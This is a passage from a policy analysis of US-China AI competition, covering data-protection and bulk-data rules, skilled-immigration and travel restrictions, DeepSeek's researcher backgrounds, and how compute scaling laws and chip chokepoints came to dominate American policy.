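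TikTok raised the same worry on a much larger scale. President Trump's August 2020 order against the app cited the risk of tracking of federal employees, blackmail and corporate espionage, but courts blocked it. In April 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the American business or lose access to American app stores. The government also feared that China could manipulate what Americans saw. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 on the basis of the app's collection of data from 170 million American users. Trump put off enforcement several times, and in January 2026 ByteDance handed the American app to a joint venture in which it kept just under 20 percent.

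The broadest measure is the Justice Department's bulk-data rule, which took effect in April 2025 and grew out of an executive order President Biden signed in February 2024. It covers dealings with China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, and with companies and people tied to them. Americans may not sell them sensitive personal data in bulk, and may sign employment, investment or supplier contracts that give them access to such data only if the arrangement meets federal security requirements. For example, an American advertising company may not sell the location histories of 5,000 phones to a firm in Shanghai. Before hiring a Chinese software supplier who could see those histories, it must restrict the supplier's access. The rule doesn't apply if the company sells the histories to a company in Ohio.

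| Type of data | "Bulk" means more than |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Fingerprints, face scans and other biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health records | 10,000 people |
| Financial records | 10,000 people |
| Names linked to device numbers and similar identifiers | 100,000 people |

Biden's order warned that hostile countries could use bulk data to build and refine AI, and could use AI to analyze the data for espionage. The belief in data therefore reached the middle grade here, since officials cited it in the decision itself. But the thresholds fit the espionage argument much better. A thousand face scans would add almost nothing to what a Chinese company can get from a single large police contract. The rule also leaves out information lawfully available to the public, such as the web pages on which developers train language models.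 Low thresholds make it harder to sell a large collection in small pieces, but they are less necessary for that because the rule already adds up sales over 12 months.

Many people who worried about China thought a privacy law would be the better remedy. A witness from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called a national law "the most logical next step" against Chinese collection of data. The institute's *House Subcommittee on Innovation, Data, and Commerce Hearing Overview* describes McMorris Rodgers as making a similar case for a national standard as part of competing with China. AI Now cites critics of a TikTok ban who pointed out that China could legally buy much the same information from American data brokers.

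Congress dealt with part of that problem in 2024, when it barred brokers from selling sensitive data to companies controlled by foreign adversaries. Both that law and the bulk-data rule restrict who can buy the data. In most states, Americans have stronger legal protection against the sale of their data to the Chinese government than against its sale to an American company.

### China's privacy law and AI rules

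China passed its Personal Information Protection Law in August 2021, about two and a half years after Sacks and Laskai described the system taking shape. The Benton Institute's *China Passes One of the World’s Strictest Data Privacy Laws* compares it to Europe's General Data Protection Regulation. The law requires companies to minimize the data they collect and get consent first, and it lets people opt out of personalized marketing. The summary also warns that the law is unlikely to limit state surveillance. In *What’s Behind China’s Laws to Protect Privacy?*, Jia and Sacks discuss this apparent split between restricting companies and preserving the state's surveillance powers.

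Two years before the law, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2019) wrote in *Data, Surveillance, and the AI Arms Race* that Chinese internet companies collected the same sort of data as American ones, but that it was shared with the government and combined with official records. Such sharing helps the police, but it gives the companies more training data only if the state passes data back, as it did in facial recognition.

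Since August 2023, companies that offer text or image generators to the Chinese public have also had to train them on data from lawful sources and get consent to use personal information. The European Union's AI Act sets data-quality duties too, for systems it classes as high-risk. The first draft of the Chinese rules would have made companies guarantee that training data was true and accurate. After companies and scholars objected, the final version asked companies to take effective steps to improve the data's truth and accuracy, and it exempted research not offered to the public. So Beijing did think strict data rules could slow its industry, and it adjusted them.

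Even so, China's rules on companies have been stricter than America's federal rules throughout the years in which Chinese models moved closer to the best American ones. That is evidence against the claim that privacy and AI rules necessarily make a country fall behind. The rules may still have slowed Chinese companies. Nobody knows how they would have done without them, enforcement is uneven, and distillation may account for some of the gain. Matt Sheehan, who wrote the 2019 comparison of the two countries' data on five dimensions and is now at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its "economic, political and social goals". A government with those aims has reasons to control data and to promote its use.

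### Data as a factor of production

In April 2020 the Party's Central Committee and China's cabinet named data a factor of production, alongside land, labor, capital and technology. The best recent account of what followed is *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), a staff brief from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. According to the brief, Beijing first gave itself legal control over data through laws passed in 2016 and 2021, then made room for trade in it. A 2022 policy known as the Data Twenty Articles laid the groundwork for data property rights and exchanges, and China set up a National Data Administration in 2023.

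The policy avoids deciding who owns data. It creates separate rights to hold data, to process and use it, and to manage products made from it, much as the Chinese state owns urban land and leases out its use. Profits therefore tend to go to the companies that collect or process data rather than to the people the data describes.

Sellers on a data exchange list datasets, or services built on them, for registered companies to buy. Exchanges also bring in firms that clean the data, check that the sale is legal and estimate a price. The city of Guiyang opened the first exchange in 2015. By 2023 government agencies and state-owned companies still accounted for most of its sales.

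According to the Commission, under 5 percent of Chinese data transactions went through official exchanges or were registered with them in 2021, and around 20 percent in 2024. Trading volumes suggest a smaller share. In 2023 the exchanges in Guiyang, Shenzhen, Shanghai and Beijing together handled about 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion), or about 5 percent of a market estimated at more than 200 billion yuan a year. Other exchanges, growth in 2024, and sales arranged privately and then registered may explain some of the difference. The Commission's staff also warn that the published figures conflict. Most Chinese companies still trade data directly.

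The accounting rules, in force since January 2024, let a company record data as an asset. Suppose a trucking firm spends 10 million yuan collecting and cleaning records of its routes. Under American and international standards, as the Commission describes them, the firm counts the whole sum as a cost that year. Under the Chinese rules it can list the data as an asset worth 10 million yuan and, if it expects to use the data for five years, charge 2 million a year against profit. Its first-year profit is then 8 million yuan higher for the same spending. The asset's value depends on what the data cost to produce, so a useless dataset that was expensive to build looks valuable on the balance sheet.

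By December 2025, 136 listed companies had recorded data assets totalling 3.8 billion yuan, an average of about 28 million yuan ($4 million) each. Another 417 unlisted companies had done the same by March 2026, more than 300 of them local state-owned firms. Larger assets make their debts look smaller, which gives them a reason to value their data generously.

Some companies borrowed against the new assets. By May 2026 they had issued 20 billion yuan of securities tied to data, but most relied on other income to repay investors. The first to rely on data alone raised 532 million yuan that month, with a guarantee from a state-owned financial company. In June the authorities stopped approving new ones because underwriting was weak and local governments were using them to get around debt limits.

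### Is the scarce data now inside companies?

The Commission argues that developers have largely used up the open web, so public text gives no one much of an advantage. The data that remains scarce is in company records, proprietary databases, and machine and sensor readings, which China's data exchanges and accounting rules are meant to make available.

The claim about public text agrees with what happened to Lee's argument, and the rest is plausible, particularly for robots. A language model can learn from the web, but a robot learning to fold a shirt needs records of movement, which the web mostly lacks. State-funded centers in Beijing, Shanghai and other places employ people to produce these records, and the online retailer JD has launched an exchange for them. China also has many factories where they can be collected. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, told Transformer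 that "abundant sector-specific data" was one of the country's advantages.

China has yet to show that it can turn this into a general lead. Large private companies keep their best data to themselves, partly because they regard it as an advantage and partly because they remember the government's crackdown on technology companies that began in 2020. Local exchanges therefore tend to get what is left, and their datasets are often duplicates or of low quality. Chinese local and provincial governments had published 478,205 open datasets by 2025, compared with 363,521 on the American government's open-data site in August 2026, but 85 percent of the data on China's open government platforms was incomplete in 2023. The head of the National Data Administration has announced 500 petabytes of high-quality datasets, hundreds of thousands of times the filtered text that OpenAI used for GPT-3, but nobody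 would expect a model to improve in the same proportion. Much industrial data is specific to one machine or process, so records from a car plant may be of little use to a hospital.

The brief's evidence is therefore stronger on what Beijing wants than on what Beijing has achieved. Its staff still suggest that Congress consider a national data strategy and ask whether American accounting standards should recognize data as an asset. They published that suggestion in August 2026, two months after Beijing stopped approving new data-backed securities.

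## The belief that talent decides, and the rules it produced on people

Some American analysts thought skilled people decided who led in AI, partly because a new AI researcher needs most of a decade of university training, while a government can open a data exchange in a year or two. Kai-Fu Lee argued in 2018 that elite researchers were becoming less of an advantage, but the CSET report *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce* (Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold, 2019) called human capital "a key determinant of nations' strength in AI" and recommended that Washington loosen its immigration rules.

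### Why people seemed to decide the contest

The argument began with the scarcity of AI researchers. The Canadian company Element AI estimated in 2018 that about 22,000 people in the world had a doctorate and could work on AI research, and that only a quarter of them knew the technology well enough to help turn research into products. Researchers also moved between countries. Many came to the United States to study, then stayed and took jobs at companies that had settled near the universities. Zwetsloot and colleagues described a loop in which good research attracts researchers, who then do more good research, much like the loop Ng had described for data.

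They warned that the loop could also start abroad, where Google, Microsoft, Facebook and others had opened AI centers to hire local people, and that those centers could grow into rival hubs. Ian Goodfellow, a prominent researcher who had worked at Google, called visa restrictions "one of the largest bottlenecks to our collective research productivity".

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, adopted the argument in its final report in March 2021. The report's chapter on people, "The Talent Competition", said that other countries would find America's advantage in immigration harder to replicate than its money or hardware. In October 2022, Washington made hardware the center of its policy toward China.

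The evidence for that ranking was thin. As CSET reported, the commissioners counted 15 immigrant inventors in the United States in 2013 for every American inventor abroad, while Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom each lost more inventors than they gained. That is an advantage over allies, but China, with far more graduates, could do well without attracting foreigners if it kept its own people at home.

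The commissioners also saw immigration as a way to slow China down. If the United States has 60 top researchers and China has 40, five Chinese researchers moving to America would widen the gap from 20 to 30, because each move raises the American count and lowers the Chinese one. They expected a larger brain drain to make the Communist Party choose between losing more people and stopping its citizens from studying and working in the United States.

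### How analysts counted researchers

There was no agreed definition of an AI expert, and estimates of the world's supply ranged from Element AI's 22,000 to more than 700,000 from the data company Diffbot, which seems to have included people with only basic skills. Zwetsloot and colleagues therefore used computer scientists as a stand-in. Of those with doctorates working in the United States, 59 percent were foreign-born. In 2017, 62 percent of doctoral students in computing were foreigners without permanent residence. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), by President Biden's economists, estimated that noncitizens made up nearly half of new doctoral graduates in fields relevant to AI, a lower share perhaps because it defined those fields differently.

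The dependence on foreigners matters less if they stay. In December 2019 CSET published career data on 2,000 recent graduates of American AI doctoral programs. About 90 percent of the foreign graduates took a job in the United States, and more than 80 percent were still there five years later. Fewer than a fifth of those who left went to China. So fewer than four in 100 foreign graduates had gone to China after five years.

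The best-known measure of talent is MacroPolo's tracker, which covers researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. According to MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, analysts drew a random sample of accepted papers and looked up each author's education and employer. The sample had 175 papers with 675 authors for 2019 and 186 papers with 867 authors for 2022. Analysts treated the country where an author earned a first degree as that author's country of origin. The margin of error is 7 percentage points for the whole group and wider for parts of it. The method misses people in company laboratories who don't publish.

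The figures below come from MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), Carnegie's later account of the tracker, and KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. The last row is the product of the second and fourth.

| Sampled NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from China, as a share of all authors | 29% | 47% |
| At American institutions, as a share of all authors | 59% | 42% |
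| At Chinese institutions, as a share of all authors | 11% | 28% |
| First degree from China, as a share of authors at American institutions | 27% | 38% |
| Chinese graduates at American institutions, as a share of all authors | 16% | 16% |

Between 2019 and 2022, Chinese graduates' share of the conference rose by 18 points, and the share held by China's institutions rose by 17. Chinese graduates in the United States made up about the same share of the conference in both years, so almost all the growth stayed in China. The proportion of Chinese graduates who worked or studied in the United States fell from 56 percent to about 34 percent.

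Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed up on the 100 Chinese graduates at American institutions in the 2019 sample. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were in other countries. The loss was a little over 2 percent a year, during a period of visa delays, prosecutions and a pandemic. But the ten who went to China included two company founders and two leaders at large technology firms. One of them, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3.

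The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell 89 percent from 2017 and 80 percent in the last year, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by the Stanford research institute HAI. If the 2017 number is set to 100, the number was about 55 a year before the latest count and 11 at that count, so nearly half of the fall came in a single year. Fortune notes that more researchers still enter the country than leave, and suggests that China's progress may be contributing to the slowdown.

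### Visas and green cards

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI is best known for its safety provisions, but it also directed the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security to speed up visas for people coming to work or study in AI, clarify the rules for immigrants with exceptional skills, and modernize the H-1B, the main temporary visa for skilled workers. Officials finished the H-1B changes in December 2024. That month they also took China and India off a list of countries whose exchange visitors often had to go home for two years before they could settle in America. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

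The order could not add visas, because Congress sets the numbers. Companies compete by lottery for 85,000 new H-1B visas a year. The United States issues about 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, which give permanent residence. Fewer than half go to the workers themselves, because their families count against the total. People from any one country can normally receive no more than 7 percent of these green cards. Huang and Arnold, also writing for CSET, put the resulting wait for Indian workers at 89 years. Canada had no such quotas and issued some work permits within two weeks.

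NSCAI proposed exempting foreigners with American doctorates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics from the green-card limits. One estimate put the effect at about 10,000 green cards a year. The House of Representatives passed a version in February 2022, as part of its bill on competition with China, and extended it to some master's graduates. About 50 former national-security officials urged Congress to keep it. The Senate's bill had no such provision, and Chuck Grassley, the senior Republican on the Senate Judiciary Committee, objected to changing immigration law this way. Negotiators dropped the exemption, so the CHIPS Act that Congress passed in August 2022 subsidised chip factories without making it easier for foreign engineers to stay and work in them. The Register cites an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that 200,000 people in the green-card queue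 would die before they got one.

The next large change went the other way. On September 19, 2025, President Trump proclaimed a $100,000 payment for new H-1B petitions, arguing that employers used the program to hire foreigners in place of Americans and hold down pay. A month later, according to *Visa and immigration policy*, a history of the fee by the American Institute of Physics, officials limited it to workers who were outside the United States. This spared students who went from an American university to an American job. They were the main source of talent in CSET's data, in which about 70 percent of the immigrants whom AI companies sponsored for permanent residence had studied in the United States.

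A court in Washington upheld the fee in December 2025. In June 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts sided with a group of states and ruled that it was an unlawful tax, and an appeals court refused in July to suspend that ruling, according to the National Law Review. In September, Trump extended the fee for a year. A judge in a third case ruled against it on September 30, and the fee was still on hold in late November.

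Homeland Security has meanwhile proposed a separate fee of $103,265 on every H-1B petition that counts toward the annual limit. Universities are exempt from the limit, so they could again recruit from abroad without paying. A startup hiring one of their new graduates paid nothing under the first version but would owe roughly a year of an ordinary data scientist's salary under this one. Large laboratories could absorb the fee for researchers who earn several times that much. They may also gain from a lottery change that, as Akin's *Major H-1B Visa Changes* (2025) explains, improves the odds for highly paid workers and reduces them for entry-level ones.

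This falls hardest on the companies that CSET most wanted to help. According to IFP, a think tank that campaigns for more skilled immigration, 66 percent of the 50 American AI startups that Forbes rated most promising in 2019 had an immigrant founder. IFP also cites CSET's estimate that 72 percent of those founders first came to the United States as students.

### Rules against carrying knowledge to China

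A government that values skilled people for what they know may also want to control whom they share it with. The Justice Department began its China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in any field. The department charged several academics with hiding Chinese jobs or funding, often without accusing them of spying. Prosecutors dropped the case against Gang Chen, an MIT engineer, in January 2022. The department ended the program a month later, partly because it had come to look biased against people with ties to China. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the American government had racially profiled them.

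In May 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers from the United States if they had links to institutions that supported China's "military-civil fusion", a policy of sharing technology between civilian bodies and the armed forces. The State Department revoked more than 1,000 visas within four months, and President Biden kept the ban. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively" revoke the visas of Chinese students more broadly, but that August Trump spoke of admitting 600,000 of them.

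Deemed-export rules cover technology shared with foreign nationals inside the United States. If a chip company in California shows a controlled manufacturing process to an engineer who is a Chinese citizen, this counts as an export to China, and the company needs a license from BIS, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. Permanent residents are exempt. The rules also leave out published information, ordinary university teaching and basic research that scientists intend to publish, which covers a great deal of AI. In 2018 BIS asked companies and universities which emerging technologies it should control, including AI. Its first control on AI software, in January 2020, covered only programs for training networks to recognize objects in satellite and aerial images.

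The October 2022 controls restricted chips and also required American citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a license before helping Chinese plants make advanced chips, even with entirely foreign equipment. Of the rules on people, this one had the quickest effect. Within days, American toolmakers pulled engineers out of Chinese factories, and the Dutch company ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 senior executives with American citizenship at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. These executives could quit or give up their American passports, and would keep their knowledge either way. BIS later exempted most Americans who worked for companies from allied countries.

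Not all of these measures came from the belief that talent decides who leads in AI. The China Initiative responded to espionage, and the 2020 ban concerned the Chinese military. The limits on Americans in chip plants rest on the view that experienced people are a bottleneck in manufacturing, but they were meant to restrict compute and did not stop Americans from joining Chinese AI laboratories. These limits show that Washington accepted part of the talent argument, that people take know-how with them when they move, but not that people decide who leads.

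The commissioners had considered such limits in 2021 and found immigration restrictions "far too blunt a tool" against technology transfer, because the restrictions would strengthen China's workforce and push American companies to do research abroad. They recommended admitting more people and targeting specific channels of theft.

Beijing has since moved toward the second option in the commissioners' dilemma. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (May 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to travel abroad. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Ghosh, 2026, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*). If it is right, China had begun restricting its researchers' travel just as far fewer foreigners were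 moving to the United States.

### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Investors were startled by how good it was and how little the company said it had spent on training. If the United States had a hold on top talent that China could not match, DeepSeek's team should have relied heavily on people trained in America. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), published by the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, traced the education and jobs of more than 200 people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers.

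More than half of the researchers had never left China to study or work, according to a Stanford HAI policy brief. Only 24 percent had any American ties, and Zegart and Johnston found that 63 percent of those had spent just one year in the United States. Nearly 70 percent of the researchers with American ties now worked in China.

A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution covered seven DeepSeek papers and their 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145, or 53.5 percent, had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. Only ten of the 31 people who appeared on all seven papers had done so. Some of the other 21 may have incomplete records, but the core team seems to have had more foreign experience than the authors as a whole. The 80 authors with an American affiliation were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations, though a few highly cited people can raise an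 average a great deal. The median for all authors was 681. Some of these citations are to DeepSeek's own papers.

The study describes both a failure of American retention and a Chinese supply of talent that no longer needs America, but its evidence for the second is much stronger. Everyone who wrote DeepSeek's papers had, by definition, worked with a Chinese company, and Chinese researchers who settled at Google or OpenAI are mostly missing from the list. The 70 percent figure therefore can't measure how many Chinese researchers leave the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang used the right method, starting with people who were already in America, and found that 87 percent had stayed.

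The two studies are compatible. America kept most of the Chinese researchers it had attracted, and DeepSeek built a leading model mostly with people who had never come to America. The American advantage in immigration may still be hard to copy, as the Commission wrote, but it matters less against a country that can train top researchers at home. Zwetsloot (2021) had already projected that by 2025 China would award 77,000 doctorates a year in science and engineering, against 40,000 in the United States. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites a count by The Economist in which half the researchers presenting at NeurIPS in 2025 had begun their careers in China.

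DeepSeek's success is consistent with the weaker claim that skilled people matter a great deal. Zegart and Johnston conclude that Washington has concentrated on compute and export controls and neglected the competition for talent. But researchers can't tell from a single company how much of its success came from its people, because they can't observe the same team with more or fewer chips.

### Why talent never became the main lever

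The tools that governments use on compute work poorly on talent, because skill has no unit of measurement comparable to the FLOP. Sastry and colleagues rated talent low on quantifiability, and the O-1 visa, for people of extraordinary ability, shows the difficulty. According to NSCAI, officials decide who qualifies by a subjective assessment that relies on academic publications, which suits professors better than engineers in industry.

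Talent also lacks a chokepoint. The United States could refuse a visa to a student in Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, but it had no authority over the student's education in China, and after 2022 there was plenty of advanced AI work to do in China. Beijing can stop its own researchers from leaving, while American law gives Washington much less power to do the same.

Admitting more skilled foreigners would have been easier in principle, and both CSET and NSCAI thought it would do more good, but the politics were difficult. Immigration law lets a president suspend the entry of foreigners whose arrival he considers harmful, and Trump used this power for both the 2020 ban and the H-1B fee. A president can't raise the number of green cards, so acting alone he can shut people out quickly but can't admit many more. Congress could, but skilled immigration is tied up with disputes over jobs, wages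 and the border, and leaders in both parties have often held back popular visa measures as leverage for a broader deal. By contrast, BIS could restrict chips under existing law without a vote in Congress, and few voters had an opinion on chips.

The belief in talent therefore reached the middle grade of influence. Officials cited it in the 2023 order and the House voted to act on it, but the measures that survived only changed procedure.

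### When models do the research

AI that does AI research could change what counts as a talent advantage. If a model can do a researcher's job, a laboratory with spare chips can run thousands of copies. Suppose one laboratory has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run 10,000 copies, while its rival has 2,000 researchers and enough chips for 2,000 copies. The first then has 11,000 workers, including the copies, and its rival has 4,000. The first laboratory's lead comes from compute, and visas and travel bans would do little to reduce it.

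The copies would also need compute for experiments, which might leave fewer chips for running the copies themselves. Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, in which more staff could not replace large experiments, implies that extra researchers of any kind would soon be waiting for chips. In that case too, whoever had more compute would have the advantage.

The value of talent to a country then depends on which people a model can replace. Zwetsloot and colleagues distinguished experienced researchers who could lead a team from entry-level engineers skilled enough to carry out coding tasks. If models take over only the engineers' work, compute lets each leading researcher direct many more experiments, so a country loses more when one leaves. If models can also lead the research, a country with enough chips has much less reason to compete for people.

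## Why officials turned to compute

By 2018 data and talent both had prominent advocates in Washington, but compute had few. The White House's 2016 report on AI mentioned more powerful computers only in passing, as one of three causes of recent progress. By October 2022 chips were at the center of American policy toward Chinese AI. Two ideas that began separately led to the change. AI laboratories found that language models improved predictably with more compute, and policy analysts argued that compute was the input a government could most easily withhold.

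### OpenAI counts the operations

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) estimated how much compute developers had used to train well-known AI systems. If a paper described a system in enough detail, OpenAI counted the operations for each training example and multiplied by the number of examples. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed rate of use, usually a third. For AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the current boom, the two methods gave 470 and 500 quadrillion FLOP.

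Training DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero in 2017 took about 300,000 times as much compute as training AlexNet had in 2012. That is 18 doublings in a little over five years, or one every 3.4 months. OpenAI's original text, quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, gave a doubling time of 3.5 months and noted that Moore's law, the steady improvement of chips, would have produced only a 12-fold increase over the same period. Most of the growth came from developers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

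OpenAI's count measured how much compute developers used, not what they gained from it. OpenAI had picked systems that used a lot of compute for their time, and it also listed important results that had used little. The Transformer was trained with roughly one twenty-thousandth as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI counted compute partly because it is "unusually quantifiable", while data and algorithmic innovation are hard to track.

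The trend did not last, either. In *Interpreting AI compute trends* (July 2018), Carey warned that experiments growing so fast would soon become unaffordable. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020, used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had two and a half years earlier. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, GPT-3 would have used several hundred times as much. A later estimate put the doubling time from 2012 to mid-2021 at 6.2 months, still far faster than Moore's law.

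### The 2020 scaling laws

Better evidence that compute improved models came in January 2020, when Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported experiments on Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They trained them on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and measured each model's loss. Loss is a penalty for poor prediction, and it is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. If a developer divides a compute budget well between model size and text, the results fit a simple formula:

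loss = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.05

Here C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. This is a power law, meaning that one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. It predicts that ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 0.89. A model with a loss of 2 typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14 percent. Ten times the compute would raise that to 17 percent, and a thousand times the compute would raise it to 24 percent. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

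These returns are poor but predictable. The pattern held as compute grew by eight orders of magnitude, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of it weakening at the upper end of that range, though they wrote that it must flatten eventually. A laboratory could therefore train small models, extend the trend, and estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it. Researchers still don't know why loss follows a power law, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), which also credits a 2017 study with finding similar regularities.

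Kaplan and colleagues found separate power laws for model size and data. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5 percent, and doubling the text lowers it by about 6 percent, as long as nothing else is limiting. They wrote that size, data and compute "must be scaled up in tandem", but they advised a developer with ten times the compute to make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this looks odd at first, because data has the larger exponent. Someone comparing inputs could conclude that a laboratory with many more chips would need only slightly more data.

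In line with this advice, OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Passing one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training compute is therefore about 6 × parameters × tokens, which for GPT-3 gives 3.15 × 10^23 operations. That matches the published figure, which is equivalent to 3,640 quadrillion operations per second for a day.

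GPT-3 also gave policy analysts a product to point to, one that could answer trivia questions, correct grammar and translate. The scaling laws predict a model's loss, but not which tasks it will be able to do.

### The Chinchilla correction

In March 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that the advice on data was wrong. They trained more than 400 models. In one set of experiments, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of different sizes on each. For each budget, the loss was lowest at an intermediate size. Smaller models had a higher loss, and so did larger models that used up the budget before they had trained on enough text. Two other methods gave similar answers, and all three implied that developers should increase model parameters and training tokens at about the same rate.

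Part of the difference came from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers lower it during training, on a schedule that should match the length of the run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models, which distorted the comparison between short and long runs. Most of their models were also much smaller.

The DeepMind team then tested its result by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On a test of 57 academic subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0 percent, and Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects. This is only one pair of large runs, but other researchers have since reproduced the finding that model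 size and training data should grow together. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) questions some of the exact figures from the team's third method.

Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter, and that ratio is enough to work out what a compute budget buys. If tokens are 20 times parameters, then compute is 6 × parameters × 20 × parameters, or 120 times the square of the number of parameters. For a budget of 10^25 FLOP:

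- parameters² = 10^25 ÷ 120 ≈ 8.3 × 10^22
- parameters ≈ 290 billion
- tokens ≈ 20 × 290 billion ≈ 5.8 trillion

Hoffmann and colleagues projected nearly the same figures for a model with 280 billion parameters: 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and 5.9 trillion tokens, although elsewhere in the paper they give 6.8 trillion tokens. Because the compute needed rises with the square of the parameter count, ten times the compute calls for only about 3.2 times the parameters, along with 3.2 times the text.

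| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Compared with GPT-3's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 29 billion | 0.6 trillion | 2 times |
| 10^24 | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 6 times |
| 10^25 | 290 billion | 5.8 trillion | 19 times |
| 10^26 | 910 billion | 18 trillion | 61 times |

By this rule, GPT-3 had far too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on. With the same compute, OpenAI could have trained a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, more than three times the text it used.

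### Data and compute as complements

Two inputs are complements if having more of one makes the other more useful. A developer with 10^25 FLOP but only a trillion tokens of text would use just 3 percent of its compute to train a model in the Chinchilla proportions, which would have 50 billion parameters. A developer with 5.8 trillion tokens but only 10^24 FLOP would use less than a third of its text to train a model in the same proportions.

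The developer with spare chips could still train a larger model on the same text, but the gains would run out. One of the formulas in the DeepMind paper writes the loss as

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and the other letters are constants. E is the part that no model can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Adding parameters shrinks only the middle term. However many chips the developer buys, the loss stays above E + B ÷ D^β until more text arrives. The formula leaves out reuse. Every run in the study made less than one full pass through its text, so these experiments can't show how much a developer would gain by training on the same text several times.

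Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that larger, high-quality datasets would play "a key role in any further scaling of language models", so the best evidence for the importance of compute was also evidence for the importance of data. Developers have since trained models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. According to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times what that ratio implies. One likely reason is that smaller models are cheaper to run, so a company with many users can save money by training a small model for longer.

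The correction did less damage to the case for chip controls, because American and Chinese laboratories both needed more public text, while only China depended on a rival and its allies for advanced chips. But Chinchilla also suggested that the controls had limits, because DeepMind had got a much better model from the same compute by using it differently.

### The input a government could withhold

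The argument about control is older than the scaling laws. In March 2018, before OpenAI published its count, Tim Hwang, then affiliated with the MIT Media Lab, wrote in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that "National policies depend critically on what can be practically controlled by a state" (Hwang, 2018). He thought that governments would struggle to restrict AI research, software or specialists but could control chips more easily, because a few companies made them in large factories that couldn't move. In 2016 TSMC had 59 percent of the market for manufacturing other companies' chips, and in late 2017 Nvidia had about 73 percent of the market for graphics chips, which most researchers used to train neural networks. Hwang expected countries competing over AI to compete largely over this supply chain. Sastry and colleagues later developed his idea into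 their four properties of a governable input.

Hwang still considered data and a small pool of qualified people the main barriers facing new companies. But compute could replace some data when a developer trained a robot in simulation or had a program play against itself, and software that designs networks might replace some specialists. Each substitute worked only in certain fields. Engineers can simulate a robot arm fairly well, but they don't understand group behavior or ecosystems well enough to simulate them.

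Hwang also warned that compute's value to policymakers "may not be permanent". Researchers might find ways to train models on fewer examples or apply what a model learned in one field to another, and fear of losing access to chips might speed up that work.

In the national AI plan of 2017, Chinese officials had already named a lack of high-end chips as one reason the country lagged. China's industry ministry also set performance targets for domestic AI chips to meet by 2020.

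### From Georgetown to the White House

In Washington, the idea first took hold at CSET, which opened in January 2019. According to press coverage posted by CSET, its director, Jason Matheny, rejected the popular view that China's data gave it an advantage in AI, saying that data is not "a general-purpose resource" and that the United States should "double down on our asymmetrical strengths". CSET researcher Saif Khan studied the chip supply chain, including which countries made the machines, the software and the chips.

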